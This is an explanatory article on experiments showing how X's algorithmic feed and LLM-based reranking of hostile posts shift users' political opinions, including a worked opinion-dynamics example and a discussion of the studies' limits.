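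The researchers examined the posts that participants saw, or would have seen, in the Following feed to see what these follows would do without the recommender. The share of these posts that came from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher among people who had switched to For You than among those who had stayed on Following. The groups' Following feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment. By the same calculation, a 9-point increase would move opinions by about 0.09 standard deviations, much closer to the measured 0.12. The Facebook results suggest that real users give their feeds less weight than the calculation assumes, so the match may be partly luck.

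The evidence has two weak points. First, the researchers could see the follows of only 556 people who started on the Following feed, and the gap between 11.7% and 8.0% who followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people. So few new followers could not shift the group's average opinion by 0.12. Most of the effect would have to come from people who already followed such accounts and added more, or from the posts themselves. Second, nobody switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect persists by combining results from two groups, one that switched it on and one that switched it off.

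### Ties in the loop

A small extension of the averaging rule shows how follows could produce the asymmetry. Suppose Ana's prejudice on the road toll is 0.3, and her long-run opinion is halfway between that prejudice and her feed's average position. She follows ten accounts that post equally often, five at +1 and five at −1. For You fills half her feed with their posts and half with recommended posts that average 0.6. She later follows five of the recommended authors, all at +1.

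| Stage | Average position of feed | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Following, ten accounts | 0 | 0.15 |
| For You, ten accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| For You, fifteen accounts | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Following, fifteen accounts | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Switching the feed on eventually moves Ana's opinion by 0.23, and switching it off moves her back by only 0.07. An experiment that only switched the feed off would therefore measure less than a third of its effect. In the real data, switching the feed off undid even less than in this example, so follows would have to matter more than they do for Ana, or something else must also keep opinions from moving back.

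Rossi's model has no social ties that could preserve a change in opinion. Once the software chooses at random, the example reader's opinion returns almost completely to its old level within ten steps. Giving the reader a longer memory would not help preserve the change, because memory slows the rise as much as the fall. Schüepp's model includes friends but keeps the ties fixed, so opinions also return to their old level after the feed is removed.

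Models with fixed ties can also produce lasting effects. Under Dandekar's rule with b of at least 1, a group that the feed had pushed across neutral would keep moving towards that extreme on its own. The follow data favour the explanation through ties, because they show that the network changed as well as opinions. The link-recommender models change the network too, but most also drop old ties, whereas follows on X remain until the user unfollows.

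Gauthier and colleagues argue that persistent follows may also explain why the Meta experiment with a chronological feed found no change in attitudes. Participants had spent years building their lists of friends and Pages while using the ranked feed, and they kept those lists during the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people stop using Facebook, and so stop seeing the accounts they follow there, have found political effects, including reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment. The argument remains untested on Facebook because nobody has yet switched on its ranked feed for people who had never used one.

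### Reordering hostile posts

In a different experiment on X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did change how people felt about the other party by reordering posts in the For You feed (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants used a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. A large language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, and the extension moved them up for some participants and down for others.

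Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2 points warmer on average, and those who saw more became about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, works. Jia stressed that the extension removed no posts, so participants could still see them all if they scrolled far enough.

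A two-point change in ten days is small but not trivial. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 0.1 standard deviations. Cunningham reports that hostility between the parties' supporters in the United States has grown by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, so the change would equal three or four years of that growth.

Piccardi and colleagues' result does not contradict the null result for affective polarization in Gauthier's experiment. Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds that differed in many ways, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the prominence of the posts most likely to cause dislike. The models would not capture the effect of that change, because they count an angry post and a polite one in favour of the toll both as +1. Moving angry posts down and polite ones from the same side up therefore leaves the average position unchanged. To represent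 the result, a model would need a second number for each post, measuring its hostility, and a second opinion for each user, measuring their feelings about opponents.

### What the experiments cannot settle

Like the Facebook experiments, both experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they largely missed how connected users influence each other. Piccardi's intervention worked only on the X website, and ten days is too short to show whether the warmer feelings last. If moving hostile posts down also changed whom people followed, some of the effect might last after people removed the browser extension, but the published results on feelings do not show whether this happened.

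Gauthier's participants were paid volunteers, about a fifth of whom dropped out, and most participants reported for themselves whether they had complied. The sample was older and better educated than many users, and it had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The researchers expect smaller effects among people who rarely open X, and they warn that the direction of the shift depends on what the platform promoted at the time. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company in 2022.

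The feed that both groups studied has since changed. Social Media Today reports Musk's claim that it has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 he announced two further changes that make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The 2023 effect may therefore differ in size or direction today. The feed can probably still influence users by leading them to follow new accounts, because the 2026 system shows posts from strangers, predicts whether a user will follow their authors, and continues to draw on followed accounts.
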